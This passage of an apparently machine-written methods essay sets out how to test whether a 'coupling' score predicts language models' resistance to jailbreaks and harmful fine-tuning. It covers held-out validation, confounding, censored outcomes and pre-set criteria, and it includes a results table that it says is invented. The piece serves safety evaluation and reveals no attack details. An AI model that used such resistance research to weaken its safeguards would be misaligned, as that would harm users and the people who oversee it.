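They fit both equations on all the methods except one, predict the resistance of the models from that method, and repeat this for every method. Random splits, which Helm and colleagues used, would put models from the same method in both the fitting and the test data. Apart from that, their study included this kind of test. With five test prompts per model, the average error was 12.5 percentage points for a standard statistical model alone and 10.8 when it was combined with the direct results and their map of model behaviour.

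Here are invented results for five methods, with errors in percentage points of resistance:

| Method held out | Average error, baseline | Average error, with coupling |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 9 |
| B | 10 | 8 |
| C | 15 | 11 |
| D | 9 | 10 |
| E | 14 | 12 |
| Average | 12 | 10 |

Adding coupling as a predictor lowered the error by a sixth and improved predictions for four of the five methods. Improvement on four out of five is weak evidence, because five coin flips produce at least four heads 19% of the time. With so few methods, the equation could also overfit. The baseline equation has five adjustable numbers, enough to fit the averages of the four methods that remain when one is held out perfectly, whether or not the predictors matter. Researchers would need more methods, or would have to combine the baseline measures into a single predictor beforehand.

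The attacks used to measure resistance should also differ from the test attack. Luo and colleagues cite work in which classifiers trained to predict successful jailbreaks did worse than chance on new families of attack, so a gain on familiar attacks may not hold for new ones.

Even if adding a measure of coupling improves prediction, coupling may not be the reason. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that studies often conclude that a new measure adds information when the existing measures are just noisy. In their simulations, the false-positive rate was highest, sometimes close to 100%, when samples were large and measures were moderately reliable.

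To see why, suppose that resistance depends only on how thorough the safety training was. The test attack and the coupling score both measure thoroughness, each with as much noise as signal. The test attack alone explains 50% of the variation in resistance, and adding coupling raises this to 67%, even though coupling does nothing to protect the model. If the researchers average nine independent repeats of the test attack, it explains 90% alone and 91% with coupling. Adding the coupling score does improve prediction for a developer who can run the test only once, but averaging nine runs improves it more.

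Controlling for the refusal rate can also hide a real effect. If coupling makes a model refuse more often, and this makes it more resistant, the control removes part of coupling's contribution. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* notes that the same statistical test applies whether the control is a confounder or part of the mechanism. We can't distinguish the two from the data alone, which is another reason to change coupling deliberately.

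### Models that never break

Suppose the outcome is the number of harmful training steps before a model reaches 80% compliance, and the attack stops after 500 steps. The result for a model that hasn't reached 80% by then is censored, meaning the researchers know only that its true value is above 500. Dropping these models would remove the most resistant ones, and recording them as 500 would treat a model that would have lasted 600 steps the same as one that would have lasted 10,000.

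Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, avoids both errors. S(t) is the probability that a model is still unbroken after step t. A model that is unbroken at step 500 contributes S(500) to the likelihood, the quantity that the analysis maximises. If the researchers check only at certain steps, a model that was unbroken at step 8 but broken at step 16 contributes S(8) − S(16).

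A simpler analysis compares only the pairs of models whose order of breaking is known. For example, suppose four invented models have coupling scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7. The first breaks at step 40, the second breaks at step 120, and the other two never break. Five of the six pairs can be ordered, all except the pair of unbroken models. The model with the higher score lasts longer in four of those five pairs, so the concordance is 0.8, compared with 0.5 expected from guessing.

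A model with a self-destructing defence such as SEAM may never reach 80% compliance because it has lost its capability. It hasn't survived in the same sense as a model that still works and still refuses, so the analysis should record collapse as a separate outcome. Otherwise, the results wouldn't distinguish cost coupling from durable refusal.

### When every model breaks

The opposite problem is an attack so strong that all the models end up nearly the same, as the undefended models of similar size did in Hossain and colleagues' tests. What remains may be mostly measurement noise. If T is the variance of the true differences between models and E the variance of the noise, the observed correlation is approximately:

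observed r = true r · √( T / (T + E) )

Suppose the true correlation between coupling and resistance is 0.7 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the models' true results have a standard deviation of 1 point, the observed correlation will be about 0.31, and a study would need about 78 independent models to detect it. If a weaker attack raises the standard deviation of the true results to 10 points, the observed correlation will be 0.69, and 14 models will be enough.

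Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ranked their networks by the true outcome plus some random noise, to see how well even a nearly perfect measure could do. With a noise level of 0.02, this ranking had a τ of 0.714 and a Ψ of 0.487, so a measure with a Ψ of 0.4 was better than it seemed. In a study of coupling, researchers could repeat each attack with a new seed and correlate the two sets of results. If the two sets don't correlate, no coupling score will predict the results either.

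Excluding models can shrink the range too. McManus, Dewberry and colleagues (2013), in *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests*, studied how well school grades and aptitude tests predict medical students' later exam results. The average correlation was 0.171 among admitted students, but they estimated it would be 0.450 if all applicants were included and the measures were perfectly reliable. Dropping models from a coupling study for low capability or excessive refusal also selects the sample. Researchers can report a corrected correlation, but it depends on assumptions about the missing models, so they should report the uncorrected one as well.

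### What would count for or against coupling?

Researchers should set the criteria before the attacks begin, including the smallest improvement that would matter. The table uses a 10% reduction in prediction error as this minimum, which is arbitrary but reasonable. Each row refers to one coupling score and one class of attack.

| Result | What it counts as |
|---|---|
| Coupling reduces error on held-out methods by at least 10%, the 95% confidence interval excludes zero, and the test attack in the baseline was reliable | For: the score predicts resistance to this attack |
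| The same, and changing coupling on purpose also changes resistance | For, and evidence that coupling itself protects the model |
| The confidence interval rules out a 10% reduction, although resistance varied widely and the attacks gave repeatable results | Against: the score adds too little to be useful |
| Higher scores consistently go with lower resistance, within and across methods | Against: the theory predicts the opposite |
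| Coupling and resistance correlate within methods, but the score doesn't help on held-out methods | For tuning a known method, against judging a new one |
| The correlation across methods disappears when the researchers leave out one method | Neither |
| Nearly all the models break, or nearly all survive | Neither: the attack was too strong or too weak |

The confidence intervals should come from resampling whole methods rather than single models, and will be unreliable with only five methods. Testing five scores against three classes of attack takes 15 tests. If no score predicted resistance and the tests were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one test would be significant at the 5% level. Dividing the 5% threshold by 15 corrects for this, but raises the number of independent models needed to detect a correlation of 0.5 from 29 to about 50.

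A correlation of zero isn't necessarily evidence against coupling as a predictor of resistance. If the study with 60 checkpoints from six methods found one, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.74 to 0.74, so the true correlation could still be strongly positive or strongly negative.
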